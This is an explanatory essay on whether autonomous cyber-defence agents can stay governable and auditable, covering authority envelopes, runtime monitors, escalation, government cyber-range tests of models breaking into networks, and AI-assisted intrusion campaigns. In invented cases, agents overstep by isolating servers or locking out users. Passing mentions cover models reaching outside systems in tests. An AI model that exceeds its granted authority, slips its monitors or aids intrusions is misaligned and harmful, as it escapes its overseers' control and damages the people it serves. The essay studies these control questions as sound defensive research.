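# Governability and auditability of autonomous AI agents: can control be reconciled with adaptive capability?

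## What it means for an adaptive agent to be governable and auditable

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. In cyber defence, such an agent may isolate a machine, revoke a user's credentials or change firewall rules, all on live systems. Its owners will want it to be governable, meaning that they can keep its authority within limits, and auditable, meaning that an outsider can check afterwards what it did. Some researchers and security bodies argue that an agent can meet both demands and still adapt well enough to match the attackers it faces. Others think defenders face a trade-off between adaptation and control.

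### From playbooks to agents

The usual setting is a security operations centre, the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. Suppose an agent there detects that files on a critical server are being renamed in bulk. This is often a sign of ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Cutting the server off may save the rest of the network, but it may also take down a customer service when there is no attack. In an invented case of this kind in *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), the agent isolates the server, ends the open sessions and freezes the account the service runs under, and the renaming turns out to be a data migration that the organisation had approved.

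Older automation handles the same event with a playbook, a prepared sequence of responses to a type of security event, which *Cyber Autonomy* (2020) calls a "pre-programmed workflow". An engineer sets a threshold, say 500 renamed files in a minute, and the software isolates the server when the count passes it. Kojukhov and Bovshover (2026) argue in *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity* that such fixed pipelines and threshold triggers cope badly when signals are incomplete or contradictory. Their great advantage is that anyone who reads a playbook knows what it will do.

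An agent can gather more evidence before it acts. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that retain the context of earlier events, extend their monitoring to related users and machines, and fetch more logs when a first detection calls for it. For the server, that might mean checking the calendar of planned changes or finding out which account started the renaming. The agent also has more options than isolating the machine or ignoring it. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) notes that immediate isolation lowers the risk but may alert an intruder, and discusses the alternative of giving the intruder some freedom to act in a controlled environment so that the defenders can learn what the intruder wants.

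Nobody writes a rule for each of these paths, which is why people use an agent and also why it is difficult to govern. The extra reach does not guarantee a better decision. In the migration case, the agent had no information about the planned change and made the same mistake a crude threshold would have made.

### Six terms and where they come apart

| Term | Meaning | In the case of the server |
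|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How much an agent may do without a person approving each action | Whether it may isolate the server or only recommend doing so |
| Adaptivity | An agent's ability to change its plan or behaviour in response to situations nobody scripted | Whether it looks for a planned migration although no rule tells it to |
| Capability | What an agent can accomplish when nothing restrains it | Whether it can tell ransomware from a migration at all |
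| Governability | The degree to which people can set, enforce, change and withdraw an agent's authority | Whether the centre can forbid isolation of this server and make the ban hold |
| Auditability | The degree to which an independent party can establish afterwards what an agent did, why, and whether it had permission | Whether an outsider can reconstruct the decision a month later |
| Assurance | Justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use | What the centre knew beforehand about how often the agent mistakes migrations for attacks |

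Autonomy and adaptivity are the easiest to confuse. A firewall rule is autonomous because it blocks traffic without asking anyone, but it is not adaptive because it does only what its author scripted. An agent can be highly adaptive, investigating freely and revising its account of an incident as logs come in, yet only hand an analyst a proposal and have no authority to isolate anything. Kang and colleagues call this an advisory state. Lazer and colleagues give a real example in CyberGuardian2, which reasons in several steps and uses tools but remains a decision-support system.

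Capability is a separate property. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs found, exploited and patched software flaws with no human help. They were capable and autonomous, but only within the contest. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that the programs' methods depended on the competition's file formats and classes of flaw, and did not carry over to the variety of real software and networks.

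An agent can also keep a complete log when nobody can stop it. If an enemy jams the radio link to an agent on a military vehicle, the agent can still record every step for investigators to read once the vehicle is home, so it may be highly auditable. But it is only partly governable, because although commanders set its authority before departure and software on board may enforce the limits, nobody can halt the agent or change or withdraw its authority while the link is jammed.

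An agent that reaches a company database through a single credential can be easy to govern but hard to audit. An administrator can cut off its access in seconds by revoking the credential. But Lazer and colleagues report that agents with database access often leave incomplete audit trails of the queries they start, so the administrator may never learn what the agent read. Even a complete list of commands would not explain why the agent chose them if the choice came from a neural network that nobody can interpret.

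*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) puts the separation in general terms. Before an action takes effect, somebody must know that the agent exists, have proof of its identity, and have decided on the action. Afterwards, an independent party must be able to check the outcome. The agent must also be what its owners believe it to be. According to the paper, each condition is necessary, and meeting one does not satisfy another. A company that describes its logs when asked about control has therefore not answered the question. Assurance is separate from all these conditions because it concerns future behaviour. A centre can have a working off switch and perfect records and still not know how its agent will behave during next week's migration.

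### Where the claim comes from

In 2016 NATO set up a research group, IST-152, to help bring autonomous cyber-defence agents into use. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018) presented the group's design in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*. The agent is software that runs on a single vehicle, vessel or drone and hunts malware that gets in. It would have to act mostly alone, because the group expected human experts to be scarce on the battlefield and communications to fail.

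Kott and colleagues' requirements already contain both halves of the later claim. The agent should learn on its own and be able to delete or quarantine software without asking. It must also observe rules of engagement, let a human controller observe, direct and modify its actions when circumstances permit, and report data that helps the controller judge whether to trust it. Kott and colleagues concede that remote control will often be impossible and that the agent may damage the computer it defends, but they weigh that risk against the death and destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. The agent must also stay hidden from the malware, which is hard to reconcile with the other requirements because any message it sends to its controllers may reveal it.

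In *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk*, Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) accept that people working by hand may be too slow against malware that spreads across a whole network. Their main question is whether anyone can manage the harm that autonomous defences may themselves do to a system's operation, safety, security or ethical standards. The remedies they discuss are machine-learning training, algorithmic feedback and algorithmic constraints, which shape an agent's behaviour in general without a person approving each action.

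In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, Kott (2023) describes the agent as "a doer, not merely a watcher" and argues that people who interrupt it in the middle of a response will probably make things worse, because cyber events are too short and the data too plentiful for human attention. Kott argues that supervisors should instead revise the agent's goals, criteria and constraints at their own pace while it keeps running. By 2023, Kott was applying this argument to self-driving cars as well as weapons platforms. Under this approach the agent remains governable, but people govern it by setting the terms under which it acts instead of approving its actions.

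Before large language models made agents far more practical, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the agents' capabilities "rudimentary and incomplete" compared with the complexity of real networks. It noted that they dealt with fewer variables and possibilities than programs that play Go or video games. The wording of the argument for governable agents changed as the agents improved. Kojukhov and Bovshover, whose proposed design has several agents weigh the system's own uncertainty before it acts, call autonomy a "governable property, not a technical inevitability". Kang and colleagues would authorise an automated action only if it is "bounded, interruptible, recoverable, and reconstructable from evidence".

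This is a bolder position than the NATO group's, which was that circumstances forced defenders to use autonomy and that this brought some risk. In the 2026 papers, autonomy is a setting that the owner chooses for each type of action and can later reduce. The evidence so far is modest. Kojukhov and Bovshover ran simulated agents on two benchmark datasets, and Kang and colleagues analysed two invented scenarios but did not take measurements in a working operations centre.

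### The trade-off

Lazer and colleagues survey much of the same field and are less hopeful: "Greater autonomy improves speed and adaptability but reduces predictability, auditability, and control." Their scale of autonomy starts at level 0, a model that answers single requests and carries minimal risk. It ends at level 4, an agent that plans, acts and learns continuously, which they rate as very high risk and "hard to audit".

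Their examples fit the pattern. Argos uses a language model to write readable rules for spotting anomalies, which makes it easier to audit, but it only detects and explains them. At the other end are XBOW and RunSybile, commercial platforms whose agents attack software to find its weaknesses. They report high success rates but offer little insight into the agents' reasoning or safety limits. Comparing products with such different purposes can reveal a tendency, but not how much auditability a given agent would lose if its owner raised its autonomy by one level.

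The survey's formula also combines two problems with different causes. Adaptivity makes an agent hard to predict, since nobody can list in advance the responses of a system that works them out as it goes. Autonomy weakens control, since no person stands between the decision and its effect. An advisory agent may surprise the analyst but can do no damage until the analyst agrees, while an automated playbook acts without waiting for approval but is predictable. The serious difficulty arises when an agent is both adaptive and autonomous, and the dispute is over how far controls outside the agent can make up for that.

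Dotterrer and colleagues, who work at the US Army Cyber Institute, describe a "control deficit", a widening gap between what agents can do and people's ability to make them trustworthy, secure and governable. Enough research might close such a gap, whereas a true trade-off between control and capability would remain however good the research became. They base this diagnosis on a literature review and three months of weekly expert discussions, so it is informed judgement rather than measurement. They also believe that the shortfalls in technology, trust and governance reinforce one another, which would make any one of them hard to fix alone.

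Neither group advises defenders against using agents. Lazer and colleagues end by recommending "bounded autonomy" with enforceable controls and human oversight, which puts them closer to Kojukhov and Bovshover than their formula suggests. The two sides disagree about how much useful adaptation will be left once the bounds are in place.

### The argument in seven premises

Spelled out, the claim that an agent can match attackers and stay under control needs all of the following.

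1. Defenders need adaptation. Fixed playbooks lose to attackers who change their methods, increasingly with the help of AI.
2. People can bound an agent's authority. They can write down an authority envelope, the set of actions an agent may take without asking, given the asset, the time and the data concerned, and still leave room for the adaptation they wanted.
3. The bounds hold. A runtime monitor, a program outside the agent that checks each action as the agent attempts it, can block whatever falls outside the envelope, even when an attacker has deceived the agent.
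4. People can intervene in time. When the agent escalates, meaning that it hands a decision to a person, that person can understand the situation and respond before the damage happens.
5. The records suffice for audit. They are complete, nobody has tampered with them, and they show the reasons for an action as well as the action.
6. Evidence of safety keeps up with autonomy. Tests justify each extension of authority, and they still apply after the agent or its surroundings have changed.
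7. Someone can answer for the harm. After a bad outcome it is possible to identify a person or organisation that had both the duty and the power to prevent it.

The other six premises hardly matter if defenders do not need adaptation, because they can then keep their playbooks. If defenders do need it, the failure of just one of the others can cause harm. In the migration case, Kang and colleagues assume that the logs were complete, that a person could have overridden the agent in time, and that the rollback (restoring the system to its earlier state) worked. Customers still lost service, even though the only fault was that the envelope did not account for migrations.

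Some actions may not need every premise. Kott almost entirely gives up on timely intervention and relies on limits that people set beforehand. Rollback can also make up for a slow human response. If the centre can reconnect a server within minutes, it matters less that nobody was awake to object. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* does not let one of its conditions substitute for another. That seems too strict for quarantining one laptop but about right for an irreversible action.

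### A weak and a strong reading

The argument's conclusion can be read in two ways, and evidence for one reading is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. Let *U* be the set of useful adaptive actions, *N* the subset of *U* that defenders need to match attackers, and *G* the set of actions that people can govern and audit. The weak reading is that people can govern and audit at least one useful adaptive action (*U* ∩ *G* ≠ ∅). The strong reading is that they can govern and audit every adaptive action defenders need to match attackers (*N* ⊆ *G*).

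One working example, even a small one, is enough to support the weak reading. Lazer and colleagues built an agent that sorts security alerts, inside software that restricts it to read-only actions and logs each decision. On six synthetic alerts, the agent caught every real threat, while fixed rules caught three quarters of them, and all 12 of its actions complied with policy. Six alerts are very few, and an agent that can only read has little chance to do damage.

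*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes giving affected communities a say in how deployed agents operate, and it supports a claim of similar scope. Its mechanism suits agents whose effects are consequential but reversible and whose outcomes someone can attest to. It excludes irreversible actions, where safety rules must take precedence.

The strong reading depends on high-impact actions, those that can disrupt a service or many users. The standard example is revoking every credential in an organisation. In the second scenario of Kang and colleagues, clocks drift out of step after maintenance, valid logins start to fail, and an agent mistakes the failures for an attack and locks everyone out. They sensibly remove mass revocation from the agent's default authority. Yet if an intruder holds stolen administrator credentials and needs only minutes, the agent may need mass revocation to match the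 intruder. The organisation would then have kept control of its agent by giving up the ability to match the intruder, and its success would support only the weak reading.

A defender of the strong reading could reply that *N* is smaller than it looks, because an agent might instead use the milder measures that Kang and colleagues list, such as limiting the rate of logins, demanding an extra proof of identity or blocking particular sources. Whether these would hold off a fast intruder is an empirical question, and the answer can change as attackers speed up, which enlarges *N*, and as engineers enlarge *G*. The hardest case is still the one that Kott and colleagues began with, a vehicle under jamming, where the need for an agent that takes destructive action alone is greatest and nobody can answer an escalation or withdraw the agent's authority.

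## Adaptation: must defenders match AI-driven attackers?

The argument for adaptive agents is that defenders who rely on fixed playbooks and human analysts may fall behind if AI lets attackers break into networks faster and by more routes. But defenders who only need to respond faster can automate their playbooks. They need a person or an adaptive agent when something happens that nobody foresaw. There is much stronger evidence that defenders need speed than that they need adaptation.

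### What models achieve against test networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures whether an AI agent can break into them unaided. On 1 December 2026 it published results for Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture. The network keeps its corporate, management and research systems apart, and its machines run software that looks for malicious activity. The designers planted a route for the attacker to find in AISI's earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. Each model started with a connection to the network and no login credentials, and had to gain administrator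 control of the research systems.

| Model (all from OpenAI) | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest success took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. All three models came out between July and November 2026, so results went from no successes to only successes in a few months at most. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), AISI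 thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or a different setup.

AISI attached several caveats. It switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results show what the models can do, not what the public can get from them. A network configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI calls this "a position of assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could have got in from outside. The network was also small, had no real users or cloud services, lacked recent patches and ran without some of the protections built into Windows.

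The most important caveat for whether defenders must match attackers is that no person or AI responded to alerts from the network's automatic protective software. In April AISI said it wanted to simulate real-time incident response, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported, but Zero Energy does not yet do so. The better model's median run lasted 15 hours, and a staffed security operations centre might well notice an intruder in that time and shut it out by hand. The result shows that attackers may soon have a very capable tool, but it cannot show that defenders need an agent to stop it.

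Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, was similarly cautious. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that many British company networks are less secure than the simulation. But Haigh said the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

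Separate tests by the security company Irregular suggest that the configuration mistake did not fully explain the jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, up from Sol's 14%, and 39% on the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top tier. The improvement is large, but smaller than on Zero Energy.

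### How fast the capability is growing

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed with 2 successes in 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At that point no model had completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. By December, two models were reliably solving a much harder network.

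AISI also tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months, or grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026, a factor of about 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI found that the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months after any single omission from its data. The research group METR's figures for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

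These horizons come from narrow tasks with no defenders, and they assume a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used in a run improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with more money can therefore get more from the same model than these horizons suggest.

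Attackers may soon no longer need models that companies monitor. Haigh expects open models, whose weights anyone can download, to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, because they have lately trailed the best models by four to six months. This forecast assumes that the lag will hold, but when AISI measured the lag earlier in 2026, it warned that the figure did not predict whether open models would reproduce the leap made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

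### What attackers have done with AI so far

In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. The operators also had to check Claude's results, which were often overstated and sometimes included credentials that did not work. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

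Ten months later, the expected wave of attacks had still not arrived. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September 2026 that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that attacks had not risen comparably.

The news since then has been worse. In November the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) described a free tool, released in July for authorised security testing, that directs language models through an intrusion from first scan to data theft. Attackers had used it since at least August, so the campaigns had begun before Martin's article. In some intrusions, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, they stole personal information on about 67,000 people. On 30 November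 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure operators. On 5 December the FBI warned of a general shift towards largely automated attacks.

Nobody has published a count showing how large the increase is. CISA gave no number, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, and neither did the FBI. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant attacks in its latest reporting year, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, but that year ended on 31 August, just as the abuse of ARTEX was beginning. Researchers have found thousands of ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though some belong to people testing their own systems. People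 still pick the targets and supervise the tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

The strongest evidence concerns speed. John Harmon of the security company Elastic cites its finding that attackers used stolen credentials on average eight minutes after the first infection. Elastic sells defensive software and so has an interest in raising alarm, but the FBI's three-hour figure is also evidence of speed. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Florian Roth of Nextron Systems, who observes that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a working system offline "can still take an hour".

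The FBI wants organisations to contain attacks automatically, by revoking stolen credentials and isolating systems without waiting for a person, and to let staff review the response afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). A playbook can both revoke credentials and isolate systems. CISA suggests deciding in advance who has the authority to contain an attack, which needs no automation. This would save much of Roth's hour if most of it goes on finding someone willing to take responsibility.

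### Ashby's law and the argument for matching

Some vendors go further and argue that defenders must answer agents with agents, as in TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*. The theoretical basis for such claims is the law of requisite variety, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby considered a regulator that tries to keep a system in an acceptable state while disturbances push it about. Let *D* be the number of different disturbances, *R* the number of different responses available to the regulator, and *O* the number of different outcomes that remain when it responds as well as it can. The law is

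log *O* ≥ log *D* − log *R*, or equivalently *O* ≥ *D*/*R*.

Ashby wrote that "only variety can destroy variety". Suppose a network faces 64 types of attack, its defenders have 4 responses, and attacks that receive the same response always end differently. At least one response must be used against 16 or more types of attack, so there are at least 16 possible outcomes. Measured with logarithms to base 2, the attacks have 6 bits of variety and the responses have 2 bits, which leaves at least 4 bits of variety in the outcomes. To secure the same outcome every time, the defenders would need 64 responses.

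Ashby's simplest version of the bound assumes that no two disturbances lead to the same outcome when they meet the same response. Defensive measures often violate this assumption. For example, cutting a server off from the network stops many kinds of attack in the same way. Ashby allowed for such cases with a further term. If up to *k* disturbances can share an outcome under one response, then *O* ≥ *D*/(*R* × *k*). With *k* = 8, the minimum for the 64 attacks and 4 responses is 2 outcomes.

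The law also counts outcomes without weighting them by severity, so 16 outcomes might all be tolerable or include one disaster. It gives only the minimum number of outcomes, which defenders can fail to achieve if they mistake one attack for another. And it does not account for time. A team of analysts may have hundreds of possible responses, but if an intruder needs only eight minutes, only the responses they can carry out in that time count towards *R*.

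Even where the conditions hold, the law requires variety, not adaptation. Sixty-four playbooks are as good as an agent with 64 responses if someone foresaw the 64 attacks. An adaptive agent is worth having when nobody foresaw the attacks, or when there are too many combinations to write out.

The answer depends on whether attackers have reached that point, and the evidence is mixed. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that the new tools change neither the techniques attackers use nor the weaknesses they target, although they do increase the variety of paths attackers try. The NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts, which suggests that prepared responses could still deal with many attacks. On the Zero Energy range, however, AISI watched the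 Astra models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen on any earlier range. This suggests that attackers with these abilities will find ways in beyond the familiar four.

No test has yet compared playbooks and agents against the same AI-driven attacker on a realistic network. The closest evidence is Lazer and colleagues' trial on six synthetic alerts, which is far too small to settle the question.

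### Why defenders cannot simply copy attackers

Defenders may need to match their attackers, but Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that they cannot do it by using AI in the same way. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, he starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

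According to Martin's account of the argument, an attacker's agent gets clear feedback. An exploit works or fails, and malware either contacts its operator or does not. The agent can use these signals to correct itself. The spies Anthropic described had trouble with false claims from Claude, but they could check a credential by trying to log in. Defenders often lack such feedback. If no attack follows a new firewall rule, the rule may have worked, or there may have been no attacker.

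Failure also does more harm to defenders than to attackers. If an attacker's agent has a 5% chance of breaking into any one organisation and tries 60 of them, it has a 95% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.95^60, assuming the chances are independent), and the 57 or so failures do the attacker almost no harm. If a defensive agent makes 200 changes a year to live systems and is right 99% of the time, it will make about two harmful changes a year, and either might take down the remote access that the whole staff relies on. Chismon remarks that some boards would think a botched defence that brought down their company's systems was hardly better than an attack.

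Chismon concludes that a person must weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it, and expects AI-driven attacks to grow while automated defence struggles to keep up. If Chismon is right, this poses a problem for the first premise, because the more defenders need adaptive agents, the further behind they will be.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, one of several security practitioners who replied in Global Security Mag, points out that attackers have constraints too. They must stay hidden, avoid identification and keep their agents away from the wrong targets, and they can go to prison. Keeping an agent on target is hard even for its makers, since models from four leading companies reached outside systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. But the threat of arrest does little to deter hackers who work for a state or live beyond the reach of the police. The campaigns so far also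 suggest that the need to stay hidden is a weak constraint. The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy enough to set off alerts, and its users seem not to mind as long as they finish before anyone responds.

Defenders can use this noise to detect attacks. The NCSC advises organisations to plant tripwires, such as false credentials in places where no legitimate user would go. When somebody uses one, defenders get the clear signal that Chismon says they usually lack. They can then automatically isolate the machine that touched the tripwire, which is fairly safe and requires no adaptation. Tripwires will be less useful if attackers' agents learn to be quiet and wary.

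Krell also suggests that organisations approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance. Each class would need a clear owner for the system concerned, a fixed check that the change is valid and a tested way to undo it. Changes with broad or uncertain effects would still wait for a person. This answers much of Chismon's worry about failure, because quick rollback limits the harm from mistakes. It helps less with the missing signal, since somebody still has to notice that the agent isolated the wrong server before anyone can reconnect it. Chismon's post offers five factors for judging how risky a defensive action is, so the disagreement is largely about how many actions will qualify as low-risk.

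### Cutting down what attackers can reach

Defenders can also avoid having to match attackers by giving them less to work with. Ashby contrasted a tortoise, whose shell blocks many kinds of blows without distinguishing between them, with a fencer who wears no armour and must parry each thrust. In terms of his law, hardening reduces *D* directly. If closing unused services removes 56 of the 64 attacks, four responses can reduce the outcomes to as few as 2, even under Ashby's strict condition.

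Roth calls the approach "defensive minimalism". Skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so an organisation with obscure software could hope that nobody would study it closely. Agents make it practical for attackers to examine everyone's forgotten subdomains and old programs. Roth would therefore have organisations remove any open port, plug-in, feature or long-lived credential they cannot justify keeping, and withdraw some services altogether. Similar measures are central to the advice from Haigh, CISA and the NCSC.

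AI can help with this work without the dangers that worry Chismon. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real faults. A failed experiment on a copy disrupts nobody, and the feedback is clear because a weakness is either there or not. Defenders who look for weaknesses this way have most of the attacker's advantages.

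Hardening has limits. The fixes must eventually reach live systems, and Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. That leaves less time to test patches, and a patch that takes down remote access is one of Chismon's own examples of defence gone wrong. Two models also got through Zero Energy, a hardened network, every time. It lacked recent patches and some standard protections, so a better-maintained network might have kept them out. But the result makes it doubtful that hardening will remove the need to respond to intruders, and the argument about adaptive agents began with that response.

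### Cyber Shield and its doubters

Under a plan called Cyber Shield, the British government intends to build "red" agents that would search networks for weaknesses and "blue" agents that would defend them in real time. Computer Weekly reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) envisages the agents working without necessarily needing human intervention. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense*, the agents would operate at national scale and exchange information securely, while each organisation kept control of its own. The NCSC also requires the AI to be reliable and explainable enough to use with confidence on working systems. Those conditions amount to a government specification for a governable agent, but the NCSC has not yet shown that anyone can meet them.

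The practitioners quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* mostly like the idea but doubt it will be carried out well. Rik Ferguson of Forescout thinks that teams working at human speed will struggle against automated attacks, but warns that in hospitals and industrial plants "the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack itself". Ferguson adds that AI cannot make up for an organisation not knowing what machines it owns. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asks what will happen to the findings of a national vulnerability scanner, which are useful only if someone has time to act on them.

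Chismon, whose agency, the NCSC, is building Cyber Shield, says that agentic defence is not ready for organisations to rely on and that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough remains an unsolved problem. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* gives examples of the research Chismon wants. Before an agent closes a network route, AI might analyse traffic logs to show conclusively that the organisation knows every route its clients use. AI might also examine a program and identify every network call the program could make. Such proofs would show beforehand that an agent could tighten a live system without breaking anything. For now, the NCSC recommends improving security by traditional means and starting with agents that advise people, for example by summarising threat intelligence.

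## Bounded authority: adapting within limits set in advance

An agent that only advises an analyst needs few limits, because the analyst decides what to do. Once the agent may isolate machines or revoke credentials itself, someone has to decide which of these actions it may take and when. Kojukhov and Bovshover leave most of that decision to the system, which takes more or less authority in each case depending on its confidence. Kang and colleagues want the owner to write the limits in advance, outside the agent, and let the agent adapt only within them.

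### A system that judges its own readiness

Kojukhov and Bovshover's design, from February 2026, divides the work of handling an incident among specialised agents. Detection agents pick weak signals out of raw data. Hypothesis agents propose competing explanations, and context agents add what the organisation already knows, such as a user's history. Explanation agents present the reasoning in a form an analyst can inspect, and governance agents hold the rules on permissible actions. A generative model coordinates the agents and provides a central point for logging.

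None of these agents can decide alone. A separate judgement function uses their combined output to assess whether the case is ready for action. It considers how uncertain the evidence is, how far the agents disagree, how complete the context is and whether the explanation satisfies the governance rules. The system then acts, escalates to a person, defers the decision, or gathers more evidence and repeats the assessment. For an unusual login, for example, the hypothesis agents might suggest business travel and a stolen account, and the context agents would look up how the user normally behaves. If the two explanations remain about equally plausible, the system escalates the case to an analyst.

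Kojukhov and Bovshover define the judgement in words and give no formula, but an invented example shows how it might work. Suppose five agents each estimate the probability that a burst of file renaming on a server is ransomware, and the system takes the average, *p*. It can measure its uncertainty in bits as

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 0 when the system is certain and 1 when the odds are even. Estimates of 0.90, 0.95, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.95 average 0.64, which gives 0.94 bits, close to the maximum. Estimates of 0.90, 0.95, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.95 average 0.89 and give 0.50 bits. A system that acts alone only below 0.6 bits would escalate the first case and isolate the server in the second.

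If the renaming is an approved data migration but none of the five agents can see the calendar of planned changes, it will look like ransomware to all of them. They will produce numbers like the second set, and the system will isolate the server with confidence. Disagreement between agents is a useful sign of conflicting evidence, but it doesn't show when they all lack the same fact.

### What the test measured

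Kojukhov and Bovshover tested the design on two standard network datasets, CICIDS2017 and NSL-KDD, which contain both normal traffic and attacks. They simulated five sources of evidence, including monitors of network anomalies and user behaviour and a set of fixed rules. Each source produced probabilities for the competing explanations and a confidence score. They then degraded the data by removing some signals, making others contradict each other, delaying some observations and altering the traffic as an attacker might to evade detection.

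On clean data, all the systems performed about equally well. With 30% noise, the accuracy of a conventional pipeline of fixed rules fell from about 0.93 to 0.61. The accuracy of a single machine-learning model was about 0.74, and that of the new design stayed above 0.84. The new design's false positive rate was between 0.06 and 0.08 in the odd-login and phishing scenarios, lower than that of either other system. The fixed rules led to immediate action in about 82% of cases, whereas the new design spread its decisions over all four outcomes. The new design's confidence also matched its accuracy closely, while the single model was consistently overconfident.

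The accuracy figures are better evidence about detection than about authority. Five sources of evidence usually withstand noise better than one, whoever decides what to do with the answer, and Kojukhov and Bovshover themselves credit the pooling of several agents. The false positive rate is more relevant to authority, because they attribute its improvement to the judgement function, and false positives rose when they removed that function. But a system can also avoid mistakes by passing hard cases to people, so some of the improvement may come from giving analysts more work.

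Altered data can imitate evasion, but the test had no live attacker to watch how the defence responded and try again. Kojukhov and Bovshover list decision latency among their measures but report no figure for it. Latency matters because their agents must confer before each action and some intruders need only minutes. They also did not test auditability by asking an outsider to reconstruct a decision from the logs. They concede that the design needs more computing power and may not be worthwhile where actions are easy to reverse.

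Even with good results on all these points, the design would still have a weakness as a way of limiting authority. The system's freedom to act grows with its own confidence, so an attacker who can feed it consistent false evidence also gains some control over what it may do. Kojukhov and Bovshover intend every agent to be "fallible and revisable". That is sensible for a hypothesis about an intruder, but strange for the governance agents, whose rules are supposed to hold when the rest of the system is wrong.

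### An envelope declared outside the agent

*SecODD*, the paper by Kang and colleagues from October 2026, borrows its central idea from the regulation of self-driving cars. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, for instance on motorways in dry weather. Kang and colleagues define a similar domain for a defensive agent, which serves as its authority envelope:

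ODD ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*.

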